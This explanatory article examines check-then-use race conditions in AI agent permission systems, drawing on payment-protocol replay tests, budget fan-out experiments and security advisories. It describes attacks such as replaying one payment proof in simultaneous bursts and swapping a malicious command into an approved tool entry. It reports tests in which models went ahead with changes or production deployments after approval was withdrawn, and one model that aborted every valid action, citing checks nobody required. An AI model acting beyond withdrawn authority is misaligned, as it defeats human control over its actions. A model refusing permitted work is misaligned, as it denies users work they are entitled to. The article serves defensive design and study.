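# Race conditions between checking and using a permission when AI agents act concurrently

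## Permissions, checks and agents that act at the same time

A race condition is a fault in which the outcome of a computation depends on how the steps of simultaneous activities interleave. Systems that let AI agents spend money, send messages or change records are prone to one kind of race condition because they usually check a permission first and act on it later. Two requests can both pass the check before either has marked the permission as used. Someone may also withdraw the permission, or the facts behind it may change, between the check and the action. Designers of operating systems described such faults in the 1970s. They recur in agent systems, where the gap between check and action can last minutes.

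### One payment, from request to effect

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model and a set of tools, which are ordinary functions such as searching a mailbox, deleting a file or transferring money. The model outputs a tool call, a short structured text naming a function and the values to pass to it. The surrounding software, often called the harness, runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next call. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, describe an agent as "a subject that writes its own program": the user states a goal, and the agent selects the calls, their order, their arguments and any further agents it brings in. A programmer of conventional software fixes the possible requests beforehand and can at least look for pairs that might collide, but an agent's possible requests are not listed in advance.

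A permission, or grant, is a recorded decision that a named party may carry out a stated action, within limits of number, amount, time or circumstance. Some permissions are standing rules, such as a daily spending limit. Others are given when a person reviews and approves a proposed tool call. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish the two terms, using "permission" for one allowed operation and "grant" for the share of a user's authority that an agent receives for a task. The distinction matters little for studying races, because in both cases software has to check a record and sometimes use up what it allows.

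Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice for $500. TanStack's *Persistence (Advanced)*, a guide for web developers, has a sample tool that would serve: it takes an amount and a recipient, and a flag on it makes human approval compulsory. A typical system would then proceed like this:

1. The model outputs a call to transfer $500 to the supplier. Because of the flag, the harness holds the call back and shows it to a person. In the agent toolkit from OpenAI, the run pauses until that person approves or rejects.
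2. The person approves, and the system writes a permission into a database, the permission store. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a 2026 lecture, lists what such a record might hold: a digest (a fingerprint computed from the exact content of the action), the approver's identity, an expiry time fifteen minutes away, and a nonce, which is a random value that the system accepts only once.
3. The run resumes and the call reaches a gateway, the component that checks. It reads the permission and compares it with the call. Is this the right payee and amount? Is the permission still in force and unused? This is the authorization check.
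4. The permission store changes the record from "unused" to "used". To consume a permission is to record in this way that it, or one unit of it, has gone.
5. An adapter, the piece of code that talks to the bank, sends the transfer, and the bank moves the money. That lasting change in the world is the effect.

*KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, divides the work along the same lines. A gateway verifies a signed grant, a shared store records the claim on it, and an adapter carries out the action. These components often run on different machines. The system can fail even when each component does its own job correctly, because another request or a change can intervene during a race window, the time between a check and a step that depends on it.

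### The older problem in Unix

A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race is a fault in which something a check relied on changes before the checked action takes place. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) details the best-known example, which comes from the Unix operating system. A program running with the system administrator's powers has to write to a file that an ordinary user names, say /tmp/X. Because the administrator may write anywhere, the program first checks whether the user would be allowed to write to /tmp/X. The check succeeds, but before the program opens /tmp/X, the user replaces the file with a link of the same name that points to the system's password file. The program then writes to the password file on the user's behalf. Several versions of the terminal program xterm had this flaw.

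Bishop and Dilger separate two conditions, both necessary for an attack. The "programming condition" is that an interval exists between two steps, the second of which relies on the first. The "environmental condition" is that someone can make the second step's assumption false during that interval. If /tmp/X were in a directory that the user could not alter, the interval would still exist but would do no harm. The $500 payment meets the first condition by construction. It meets the second whenever another request can use the same permission, or a person can withdraw the permission or change the invoice. A second agent that works for the same user and does exactly what the user asked is enough to meet the second condition, so no attacker is necessary.

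The Unix case also shows the risk of relying on names. The operating system looks up a path name each time it is used, so another process can redirect it between uses. A file descriptor, the handle a program gets when it opens a file, refers to the file itself, and no other process can redirect it. An approval to pay "the supplier" is like a path name if the software looks up the account number only after the person has agreed. An approval to pay a specific account number is closer to a descriptor, although it doesn't guarantee that the invoice is still due.

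Bishop and Dilger traced the idea of a race between checking and using to two research projects of the 1970s, Protection Analysis and Research Into Secure Operating Systems. Carlstedt (1978), in *Protection Errors in Operating Systems*, a report from the first project, describes an early example. A system routine validated the parameters that a user's program had passed to it and then used them. Just before calling the routine, the user could start reading a file into the memory that held the parameters, so that their values changed after the routine had validated them but before it used them.

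### Two different faults

Double consumption occurs when two requests both succeed using a valid permission meant for one. Two copies of the $500 request reach the gateway together, the record is still marked "unused" when each is checked, and the supplier receives $1,000.

The same thing can happen to a shared allowance. In an example from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026), a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day, and two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit. Either transfer is acceptable alone, but if both checks read the figure 9, both transfers go through and the team has spent 11. Peng and Wu also produced this kind of outcome in tests of existing agent-governance tools. The two agents draw on different accounts, so comparing account balances would not reveal that they are competing for the same limit.

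A permission can become stale even when there is only one request. Suppose a person approves the payment at 10:00. At 10:04 the supplier cancels the invoice, or a manager withdraws the approval, and at 10:05 the adapter still sends the $500. The permission was valid when it was checked, but by the time the payment went out, it had been withdrawn or no longer fit the facts. Such errors can occur without any visible sign. In a browser test in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), an unprotected run changed an account to which the action had been redirected and displayed "Change saved". *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a review of 39 papers, attributes many such failures to one root cause, authorization that software checks once and then trusts indefinitely. The review finds this problem in permissions, files that agents have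 read and tool descriptions.

It is useful to distinguish double consumption from stale authorization because they need different remedies. Sending every request for the payment through one record that allows only one to succeed prevents double consumption of that permission. However carefully that record is kept, though, it will not show that the supplier has cancelled the invoice. The two could still be described as one fault. Peng and Wu use "stale authorization" for the budget example as well, because the first transfer changes the state on which the second decision rested, and this is correct as a description of the database.

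### Atomic and linearizable operations

An operation is atomic if it happens as one indivisible step, so no other operation can occur partway through it. In the payment example, the check and the consumption are not atomic when the gateway reads the record and the store changes it in a later step.

Herlihy and Wing's *Linearizability* (1990) defines a related term for how a shared record behaves when many parties use it at once. A record is linearizable if every operation on it appears to take effect at a single instant between the operation's start and its end. Any set of overlapping operations must therefore give results that some one-at-a-time order could also have given, and an operation that finished before another began must come first in that order.

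A simple permission store might have one operation, "use", which returns "granted" the first time it is called and "refused" every time after that. Request A runs from 0 to 30 milliseconds, and request B runs from 10 to 40. Because they overlap, either one may be granted and the other refused. Granting both would be incorrect, since no order of the two operations would produce that result. If B had started at 50 milliseconds, after A finished, the only correct result would be to grant A and refuse B. Herlihy and Wing give a close parallel in which one process inserts an item into a queue once and two others each remove it, a history they call clearly unacceptable.

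A linearizable store is not enough to prevent double consumption. Suppose the store offers two linearizable operations, "read" and "mark as used". A reads "unused", B reads "unused", A marks the record, B marks the record, and both payments go out. Each of the four operations took effect at a single instant and returned a correct answer, and the sequence is legal for a record of this kind. Linearizability applies to each operation separately, so it prevents double consumption only if checking and marking are one operation. The guarantee also doesn't extend to the bank, which moves the money at some other time and keeps its own records.

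### Why agents meet these races often

Carlstedt observed that errors of this class seldom occurred by accident, because they usually required two processes to touch the same data within a very small interval. When they did occur, people tended to blame the hardware or some obscure bug. The errors' rarity depends on that interval being small, but an agent may call a language model between two steps, and the call takes seconds or sometimes minutes.

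Suppose that competing requests arrive at random, one per minute on average. The chance that at least one arrives in a window of *w* minutes between checking a permission and using it is 1 − e^(−*w*). That is about 1 in 60,000 for a window of one millisecond, 39% for 30 seconds, and close to 100% for ten minutes. The rate is only illustrative, and real requests from agents are not independent. They tend to come in bunches, which makes even short windows risky.

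Parallel tool calls are one reason agents' actions bunch together. They are on by default in Claude models, according to Anthropic's guide *Parallel tool use*. Anthropic's *Encouraging parallel tool calls with a batch tool* (2025) says that current models usually make several calls in one turn when a request clearly needs more than one tool. The harness determines whether those calls run at the same time. Developers can switch the feature off, but this limits only the calls within one response and doesn't affect a second agent running elsewhere.

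Second agents are common because an agent can hand parts of a task to sub-agents. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, each with a limit of one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. This doesn't require a race, since they would also buy two if they bought one after the other. The obvious fix is to make both draw on a single shared permission, but then they do race for it. Approval systems can cover delegation to sub-agents. In OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide, an approval request from a tool inside a nested agent appears on the outer run, where a person decides on it.

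Retries add unplanned competing requests. When a payment request times out, the bank may or may not have carried it out. A conventional program would send the identical request again, which gives the bank some chance of recognising it as a repeat. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead form a new plan and change the amount, split the payment or switch to a different tool, so the second attempt no longer looks like the first.

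Retries can also create duplicate permissions. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) warns that if the software treats a repeated confirmation prompt as a new event, one decision by the user can create several authorizations, each of which would pass a correct single-use check. *KedgeFlow* has a similar limit. Its guarantee covers each permission separately, so two permissions issued independently for the same payment both remain valid.

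Waiting for a person's approval can create the longest window between checking a permission and using it. OpenAI's *Results and state* guide explains how to save a paused run, with its pending calls, for a review that may happen later. The state that the run depends on can change during the pause. In Peng and Wu's example, one agent's transfer goes to a human reviewer when the team has spent 9 credits. Another agent spends the last credit during the review, so the budget is gone by the time the reviewer approves the transfer.

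Several such requests may also be waiting at once. *SemaClaw* (2026) presents a system for personal agents in which a single component collects approval requests from all running agents, shows them to the user as chat messages with buttons, and uses an identifier to return each answer to the agent waiting for it. The agents don't need to coordinate with each other. The identifiers keep the answers from getting mixed up, but the user gets no warning that two of the requests draw on the same $500.

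## How two requests can both spend one permission

The most obvious program for a single-use permission reads the record, tests it, carries out the action and then marks the record as used. For the $500 invoice, it could look like this:

```
pay(permission_id, payee, amount):
    record = store.read(permission_id)                  # read
    if record.status is not "unused"
       or record does not match payee and amount:       # test
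        return "refused"
    bank.transfer(payee, amount)                        # act
    store.write(permission_id, "used")                  # mark as used
    return "paid"
```

This program works correctly if requests come one at a time. A request that starts after another has finished reads "used" and goes no further. Now suppose that request B arrives 20 milliseconds after request A, and that the bank takes 300 milliseconds to make a transfer:

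| Time | Request A | Request B | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | reads "unused" and passes the test | | unused |
| 5 ms | starts the $500 transfer | | unused |
| 20 ms | | reads "unused" and passes the test | unused |
| 25 ms | | starts the $500 transfer | unused |
| 305 ms | marks the record | | used |
| 325 ms | | marks the record | used |

The supplier receives $1,000, and neither request produces an error. The record doesn't show that anything went wrong, because marking it twice leaves it in the same state as marking it once.

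A counter can also hide the overspending. Suppose a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits, and two requests for one credit each arrive together. Both might read 9, add 1 and write back 10, so the counter shows 10 although the team has spent 11. Database specialists call this a lost update. If each request instead has the store add 1 to the current value, the counter ends at 11, which reveals the overspending but doesn't prevent it.

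### Four of the six possible orders

Only two steps of each request decide whether both get through: the check (C), which covers reading and testing, and the consumption (U), which marks the record. Each request must check before it consumes. That leaves 4!/(2! × 2!) = 6 ways to interleave the steps of A and B:

| Order of steps | Who passes the check |
|---|---|
| C(A), U(A), C(B), U(B) | A only |
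| C(B), U(B), C(A), U(A) | B only |
| C(A), C(B), U(A), U(B) | both |
| C(A), C(B), U(B), U(A) | both |
| C(B), C(A), U(A), U(B) | both |
| C(B), C(A), U(B), U(A) | both |

A request that fails the check never reaches U, so the count treats its U as a step that changes nothing. Both requests pass whenever both checks come before either consumption, which happens in four of the six orders. The proportion of orders in which more than one request passes grows with the number of requests. Among *n* requests, only one passes if the first check is followed immediately by its own consumption, which happens in 1 out of 2*n* − 1 orders. For three requests that is 18 of 90 orders, and for ten it is one in 19.

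The orders are not equally likely, so these fractions are not probabilities. In a quiet system, one request nearly always finishes before the next begins. But once two requests overlap at the wrong moment, most of the possible orders let both spend the permission, so double consumption doesn't require an unusual sequence of events.

If the program marked the record before paying instead of afterwards, the same six orders would be possible. The gap between C and U would shrink from the bank's 300 milliseconds to perhaps a few, which makes the bad orders less likely, but all of them could still happen. To prevent them, the store has to check and consume the permission in one indivisible step.

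### How often unrelated requests collide

A simple model gives a sense of the odds. Suppose that two requests make their checks at random, independent moments within a period *T*, and that each consumption follows its check after a time *w*. Both requests pass if their checks fall less than *w* apart. Picture a square with sides of length *T*, with the time of A's check along one side and the time of B's along the other. The points where the two times differ by at least *w* form two right-angled triangles, which fit together into a smaller square with sides *T* − *w*. The chance that both pass is therefore

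P = 1 − (1 − *w*/*T*)²

If two requests arrive within a 10-second period and the window is 0.05 seconds, as it might be for a program that only has to reach a database, the chance that both pass is 1 − 0.995², or about 1%. If the window is 1.7 seconds, a plausible gap between two of an agent's tool calls, the chance is 1 − 0.83², or about 31%. With *n* requests, the exponent becomes *n*, and P is the chance that at least two of them pass. Ten requests in the same period would give about 5% for the short window and 84% for the long one.

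The assumption that requests arrive at random is weak, because someone who wants to use a permission twice can send the requests together. If ten copies arrive within 0.02 seconds and the window between check and use is 0.05 seconds, every check finishes before any request uses up the permission, so all ten pass regardless of the nominal 10-second period.

Agents can produce the same pattern without bad intent, for instance when a parent agent starts several sub-agents at nearly the same moment. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, point out that client libraries and load balancers retry requests, and that concurrent workers can present the same payment again. The 1% figure is therefore a fair estimate only for unrelated requests.

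### One payment, several deliveries

x402, the protocol that Li and colleagues studied, provides the most direct evidence of this fault in running services. It lets agents pay for web services one request at a time. A server answers an unpaid request with the web status code 402 ("Payment Required") and a price. The client repeats the request with a payment proof, which is a signed authorization for one transfer. An intermediary called a facilitator verifies the proof in milliseconds and later settles it by submitting the transfer to a blockchain, which takes longer.

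The payment proof is the permission, which verification checks and settlement consumes. The effect is whatever the server delivers, such as a page of data. If the server delivers after verification without waiting for settlement, the effect can happen inside the race window.

Hwang and Choi, in *Exploiting the Two-Phase Gap in the x402 Protocol for Autonomous AI Payments*, a poster for the 2026 NDSS security symposium, tested seven public services for this fault. They obtained a valid proof from each service in the normal way and then sent bursts of ten simultaneous requests that all carried the same proof. Five services delivered once per burst. The other two delivered repeatedly:

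| Service | Requests in the burst | Deliveries per burst |
|---|---|---|
| x402 reference and demonstration site | no varying content | 4 and 5, in two bursts |
| Blockchain data service | identical | 2 to 10, over four bursts |
| Blockchain data service | same proof, different content | 6 to 10 |

The blockchain recorded exactly one settlement in every burst. The data service's deliveries ranged from 2 to 10 under identical conditions, as expected if the outcome depended on small differences in timing. Seven services and a few bursts are too small a sample to estimate how common the fault is, and one of the two vulnerable services was a demonstration site.

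Each proof contains a nonce, so the blockchain correctly charged the buyer only once, however many copies were sent. The sellers bore the loss because their servers had already delivered the goods by the time this consumption step ran. In the invoice example, by contrast, the payer loses the extra $500.

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, found a much lower rate when they tested Coinbase's production facilitator through their own merchant server. Of 50 rounds of 20 simultaneous requests, 6% led to a double delivery and none led to more than two deliveries. The success of a burst also depends on the width of the window and how the server handles overlapping requests. Ling and colleagues also cite a later bug report from production, in which four out of five simultaneous requests received the same proof of settlement. They found no duplicate nonces on the blockchain,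 so an audit of the ledger alone would have found nothing wrong.

Li and colleagues found the opposite extreme on their own test server, which kept no record of the payments it had already accepted. Whether they sent 5, 10 or 50 copies of a proof, every copy led to a delivery. They also sent 1,000 copies at once to a live service that used test money. The most they got in any round was 248 deliveries for one settlement, so that figure isn't an estimate of the typical result.

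The result from a software library with two modes was more informative because the proof was the same in both and only the order of settlement and delivery differed. In "optimistic" mode, the library responded without waiting for settlement, and again every copy led to a delivery. In "pessimistic" mode, it settled first and delivered only once, regardless of the number of copies.

The facilitator can also contribute to the problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, tested 15 facilitators that together handled 99% of the x402 transactions they observed, and confirmed a race in one of them. Its verification service kept no state and did not reserve the payment, and its settlement service did not tie a settlement to a specific verification. Simultaneous requests with the same proof could therefore all pass.

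Wang and colleagues list twelve facilitators that might let buyers get services for free, but not all of these cases are races. They confirmed only two, and one of those failed to check that the buyer had enough money. They report a high risk for the other ten, mostly because a specially written signature could pass verification and then fail at settlement. They did not test this on other people's shops.

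The fault also affects permissions for an amount rather than a single use. Some x402 services sell AI output by the token (a short piece of text), so they don't know the price until the model has finished. The buyer signs a spending cap, and the server checks that at least a small minimum remains, delivers the output, and then charges the buyer. Ling and colleagues sent 50 simultaneous requests to a setup of this kind with a cap of 10,000 units. All 50 passed the check and received output, worth 47,277 units in total. Only four charges went through, for 1,057 units.

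Ling and colleagues attribute the 46 failed charges to the cap. This is somewhat puzzling, since the four successful charges used only about a tenth of it and the average request cost less than 1,000 units. The setup also limited settlements per second, which may have contributed. Either way, the check compared each request with the same untouched balance, without accounting for the other 49 requests.

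### Three child agents and one budget

Budgets inside an agent system can fail in the same way. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 confirmed incidents in which LLM agents overran their budgets, drawn from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects between 2023 and 2026. The other 47 entries in its catalogue are 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 feature requests and 5 borderline cases.

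Most of the entries are not races. The largest group, with 27 entries, is retry loops. Khan places 11 entries, from six frameworks, in a group called delegation fan-out, where the problem comes from handing work to child agents. That number is approximate, because two people who sorted the entries into Khan's eight groups reached only moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Khan also searched specifically for budget problems, so the catalogue is evidence that they recur but not of how often.

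To isolate the fan-out race, Khan wrote a small program in which a parent starts three child agents at once, and each child makes one call to the model Claude Haiku 4.5. A child estimates beforehand that its call will cost 31 units. The call actually costs 23. The three share a budget of 60 units, and in the unprotected version each child runs code along these lines:

```
if budget.can_admit(31):                 # check
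    reply = await call_model(prompt)     # act
    budget.record_spend(reply.cost)      # consume
```

This code can race even though it all runs on a single thread and no two lines ever execute at the same instant. Python's asyncio library, which Khan used, runs many tasks on one thread by switching between them. A task keeps the thread until it has to wait at an `await`, and other tasks run while it waits.

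The first child finds that 0 + 31 is within 60, sends its call and pauses. The counter is still at 0 when the second child checks it, and again when the third does. All three calls go out, and as the replies come back, the counter rises to 23, 46 and 69.

The race can occur because the `await` falls between the check and the record of spending. Without an `await` there, no other task on that thread could run between the two steps. But the program can't record the cost earlier, because the cost isn't available until the reply arrives. Until then, it can only set aside an estimated amount.

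Khan compared the unprotected version with four others, running each 30 times:

| Arm | Program | Cap | Children admitted | Average spend | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Python, shared budget, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| B | Python, shared budget, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| C | Rust, budget split in three | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
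| D | Rust, budget split in three | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| E | Rust, shared budget, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

In arm B, a lock lets only one child at a time check the budget and set aside its 31 units. This leaves 29 units, too few for another child, so the program refuses the other two. The first child returns the 8 units it didn't need, but only after the refusals. Arm B avoided overspending, but if the children had run one after another, two of them would have fit within the budget, using 46 units in total.

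Arms C and D rely on the programming language Rust, whose compiler can enforce that a value has only one owner at a time. The parent divides the budget into three separate values and gives one to each child. With a cap of 60, each child has 20 units, which is below the estimate of 31, so none makes a call. With a cap of 100, each has 33 and all three make a call.

The four zeros in the last column differ in strength as evidence. Arm C could not overspend because it did nothing. The unprotected program would also have stayed within arm D's cap of 100, since three calls used only 69. When Khan varied the cap, the unprotected program overspent only if the three calls together exceeded it. Arm E's much shorter prompt used 1 unit per call, so three calls could not have come near 60. Its useful result is that it admitted one child out of three, as arm B did. The cleanest comparison is between A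 and B, which had the same language, prompt and cap.

Khan's experiment shows how this failure can happen, but not how often it happens in practice. The program failed in 30 of 30 runs, but Khan set the model to give almost the same output each time, so the runs are close to one observation repeated. The program was also a constructed example rather than code from a real product.

Arm B works only if the programmer remembers the lock wherever the program spends from the budget. Rust adds protection against forgetting it. Khan tried three ways of writing arm A's sharing pattern with the single-owner budget type, and the compiler rejected them all. This protection covers only one running program. Copies of an agent system running on several machines still need a shared store to keep their combined spending within the cap.

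### Login attempts in OpenClaw

A rate limit also permits only a set number of actions, and it can fail in the same way. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own machines, can protect access with a shared secret and limits the number of login attempts per key. According to VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-41913* (2026), the official public record of the flaw, versions before 2026.4.4 had a race condition that let simultaneous asynchronous attempts exceed this limit. The flaw affected connections that can use Tailscale, a private networking service.

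The record lacks detail about the code, but the account fits the pattern of Khan's arm A, in which several attempts get past the limit before the program counts the earlier ones. OpenClaw runs on Node.js, which, like asyncio, normally switches between tasks on a single thread.

VulnCheck rated the flaw 6.3 out of 10 (medium) on version 4.0 of the standard severity scale and 3.7 (low) on version 3.1. The day after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a note that listed no known exploitation. OpenClaw's advisory on GitHub, *GHSA-25WV-8PHJ-8P7R* (2026), states that the assistant is meant for a user who controls it locally, not for many customers sharing it as a service. Exceeding the limit would give an attacker more guesses at the secret, but one of them would still have to be correct.

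## How a permission goes stale before the action

A stale permission can cause harm with only one request, whereas double consumption requires two. After the system checks a permission, someone may withdraw it, tighten the policy behind it, or change the resource it covers, and the request still goes ahead.

### A deployment with an unchanged artifact

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Igor Santos-Grueiro describes an agent that has to deploy an artifact, meaning a packaged build of a program. One service stores the approval and another stores the artifact. With invented times and version numbers, the failure looks like this:

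| Time | Event | Approval | Artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A manager approves the deployment | live | version 7 |
| 10:01 | The agent reads the approval and starts preparing the request | live | version 7 |
| 10:04 | The manager withdraws the approval | withdrawn | version 7 |
| 10:05 | The agent sends the request, and the service confirms that the artifact is still version 7 | withdrawn | version 7 |
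| 10:06 | The service deploys the artifact and reports success | withdrawn | version 7 |

The check at 10:05 only detects changes to the artifact. If someone had replaced the artifact after the approval, the service would have found version 8 and rejected the deployment. HTTP has a similar check, the If-Match header, which tells a server to apply a change only if the resource still has the stated version. But the manager's decision is not part of the artifact, so withdrawing it doesn't change the version number. Each service has correct information about its own record, but the deployment goes ahead because nothing reads the approval again after 10:04.

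### Seventeen advisories and five races

To see whether real products fail in this way, Santos-Grueiro collected security advisories, the notices vendors publish about flaws they have fixed. He set the selection criteria before reading the advisories. Each had to name a fixed version, an approval or policy, and a lasting effect outside what that approval or policy covered. Seventeen met the criteria, and they come from OpenClaw, the code editor Cursor, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

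Something changed between approval and execution in only five of the seventeen:

| Product | Approved | Changed afterwards | What the fix does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | an entry for a tool server | the command in the entry | asks for a new approval if the entry changes |
| OpenClaw | the command `sh ./script.sh` | the contents of the script | compares the script with a snapshot from the approval |
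| OpenClaw | a command given by name only | the program that the name leads to | checks that the name still leads to the approved program |
| OpenClaw | a command in a certain folder | the target of a link used as that folder | refuses a link as the working folder |
| OpenClaw | an action waiting in a queue | the operator's policy | checks the current policy on delivery |

The Cursor flaw left the race window open for as long as a project kept an approved entry. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an attacker with write access to a shared code repository could wait for a collaborator to accept a harmless entry and then swap in a malicious command. Cursor ran the new command without a warning or a second prompt.

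The next three rows show the weakness of approving a name. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) explains that a caller could get a script approved and then rewrite it, because the words of the command stayed the same. GitLab's *GHSA-q399-23r3-hfx4* (2026) gives the example of `tr`, a small text tool. The operating system searches a list of folders for `tr`, so a change to the search can lead to a different program. The folder redirection in GitLab's *GHSA-mwcg-wfq3-4gjc* (2026) closely resembles the file race that Bishop and Dilger described in 1996.

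The permission itself changed only in the last row. OpenClaw can queue an action for a node, a separate machine that runs commands for the assistant. NVD's *CVE-2026-35648 Detail* states that OpenClaw delivered such actions without checking them against the current policy, so an action could still run after a policy change that should have stopped it. VulnCheck rated the flaw's severity as low, at 2.3 out of 10. GitHub's *GHSA-WJ55-88GF-X564* (2026) confirms that newer versions check again on delivery. This shortens the period in which a policy change can be missed but doesn't eliminate it, because the node runs the command some time after delivery.

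The other twelve advisories don't describe races. In one, OpenClaw's approval text left out some of a command's arguments. In another, a user approved one exact version of a Claude Code plugin, but the software fetched the newest code from a branch with the same name. These failures would have occurred even if nothing had changed between approval and execution, so a shorter window would not have prevented them. The vendors assigned CWE-367, the standard category for time-of-check to time-of-use races, to four of the five race advisories and to none of the other twelve.

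The seventeen advisories show that both problems occur in products people use, but not how common either one is. Thirteen of them concern OpenClaw alone.

### What agent frameworks check after an approval

Many developers build agents on frameworks that include an approval step, and Santos-Grueiro examined two of them. LangChain's approval component (version 1.4.4) matches the reviewer's decisions to the waiting tool calls by their position in a list. OpenHands (version 1.47.0), a toolkit for coding agents, runs every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither rereads the approval policy or any outside state when the tool runs.

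Some other tools check more. OpenAI's toolkit looks up the decision at execution and ties it to the specific call and a fingerprint of the call's arguments, which guards against a swapped request. Claude Code's documentation says the software checks again where a file path leads when it opens the file. Neither measure would detect that a supplier had cancelled an invoice. A framework could reread such a fact only if someone had specified that the approval depended on it.

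Santos-Grueiro tested this in LangChain with five models. Each model worked on five tasks in which a record's owner changed something after the model had requested a write. The models reached that point in 23 of 25 runs, with 28 writes waiting for approval. LangChain applied all 28 without valid authority. The models could not have prevented this, because LangChain showed them the state when they requested the write and gave them no further turn before it ran.

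An agent can also make its own approval stale. In another LangChain task, all five models put two writes to the same ticket into one message, and the reviewer approved both when the ticket was at version 7. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second write no longer applied, but LangChain carried out that write in all five cases. Whether this does harm depends on the policy. The test tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, which would also rule out two harmless edits to unrelated fields.

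### Whether agents notice the change

The agent might check the permission again even if the software doesn't. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* tests this with 18 tasks in which an agent reads a record, prepares a change and writes it to a local service. The instructions allow the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still hold. When the agent's first preparation or write returns, the owner withdraws the approval or changes one of those conditions.

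Each task ran with two such changes, which makes 36 runs per model in each of three settings. In the silent setting, the agent received no signal. In the notice setting, the result of the preparation step included a factual message about the change. In the status setting, the agent received no message but could call a tool to ask about the current status. The table counts runs in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorized change, on a service that didn't check for itself:

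| Model | Silent | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it used the tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's service refused some of its runs under a cybersecurity rule that also catches harmless work.

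The silent results look worse for the models than they are, because in 22 of the 36 runs none of the agent's tools could have revealed the change, and anyone in its place would have made the same mistake. The other 14 runs are more informative because the agent could have found the problem by reading the record again or waiting for a pending step. Gemma still made an unauthorized change in 13 of them, Qwen in 11, Sonnet in 9 and GPT in 8. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 it answered.

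Notices worked well for the three stronger models. Qwen failed 15 times, and in 12 of those cases it sent the write in the same message as the preparation, so the notice could not arrive in time. Parallel tool calls can therefore make a warning ineffective as well as create competing requests.

The status tool helped much less because most models seldom used it, and only GPT used it regularly. Sonnet completed all 72 of its runs in which authority didn't change, so its 22 failures with the tool available don't reflect a general inability to do the work.

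A set of coding tasks like the deployment example gave a similar result. Agents had to fix a bug, test the fix and publish it, and their instructions named a command for checking the approval's status. The approval lapsed silently after the agent read it. When the publishing service checked only the state of the code repository, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production without authority in all 12 runs, and their code passed the tests. None of the three checked the approval's status before first trying to publish, even in matching runs where the service also checked the approval.

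Models can also make bad decisions when they have clear information. In a simpler test, a flag marked actions that were no longer valid, and the model had to choose between committing and aborting. Qwen committed in 207 of 215 flagged cases. GPT committed in only 4, but it also aborted all 54 valid actions, citing a need for further checks that the test didn't allow.

### Benchmark scores that miss the problem

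Ordinary measures of success can hide these failures. In the tau-bench benchmark, an agent serves simulated customers, and the scorer compares the final state of a shop's database with the expected one. Santos-Grueiro took three of its tasks (an address change, a return and a cancellation) and added a permission, stored outside the database, to act on the customer's account. In one condition, he withdrew the permission immediately before the agent's first change.

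Each of the five models attempted each task once in that condition. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet each made an unauthorized change in all three of their runs, and Qwen did so in one. The official scorer gave all 13 of these runs full credit. A high score therefore does not show whether the agent still had authority to act, though this is not a defect in tau-bench, which had no record of the added permission.

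These 13 runs also provide little evidence about the models' judgement, because the withdrawal came too late for them to see. In a separate condition, the agent received a notice when it first asked about the permission's status. Qwen never asked, so it did not receive the notice. All the models that received it held back.

The tests support sending notices to agents but not relying on them. Conditions in the tests were favourable, because the instructions spelled out the rule and the notices came promptly. A permission can also always be withdrawn after the agent last checks it. The service that applies the change therefore has to check authority itself. Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, is built around such a check.

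### Revocations that have not reached every copy

Checking a permission again helps only if the check reads the current version. Large systems keep many copies of their permission records, and a copy that doesn't yet reflect a withdrawal will still show the permission as granted.

*Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google handles this in the system that stores permissions for Drive, Calendar, YouTube and other services. The system holds more than two trillion access rules and copies them to over 30 locations. Its designers wanted to prevent what they call the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new text. If a server checks Bob's access against a copy of the list from before his removal, Bob can read the new text.

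Always consulting the latest data would solve this, but it would require slow communication between continents and make the service less reliable. Zanzibar instead gives every change a timestamp that respects cause and effect, so Bob's removal has an earlier time than Charlie's edit. When Charlie saves the text, the application obtains a token called a zookie, which encodes the current time, and stores it with the text. Later checks on that text include the zookie, and Zanzibar must answer from data at least that recent:

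T(check) ≥ T(edit) > T(removal)

Any permitted check therefore takes Bob's removal into account. SpiceDB, a permission database from AuthZed, has an equivalent called a ZedToken.

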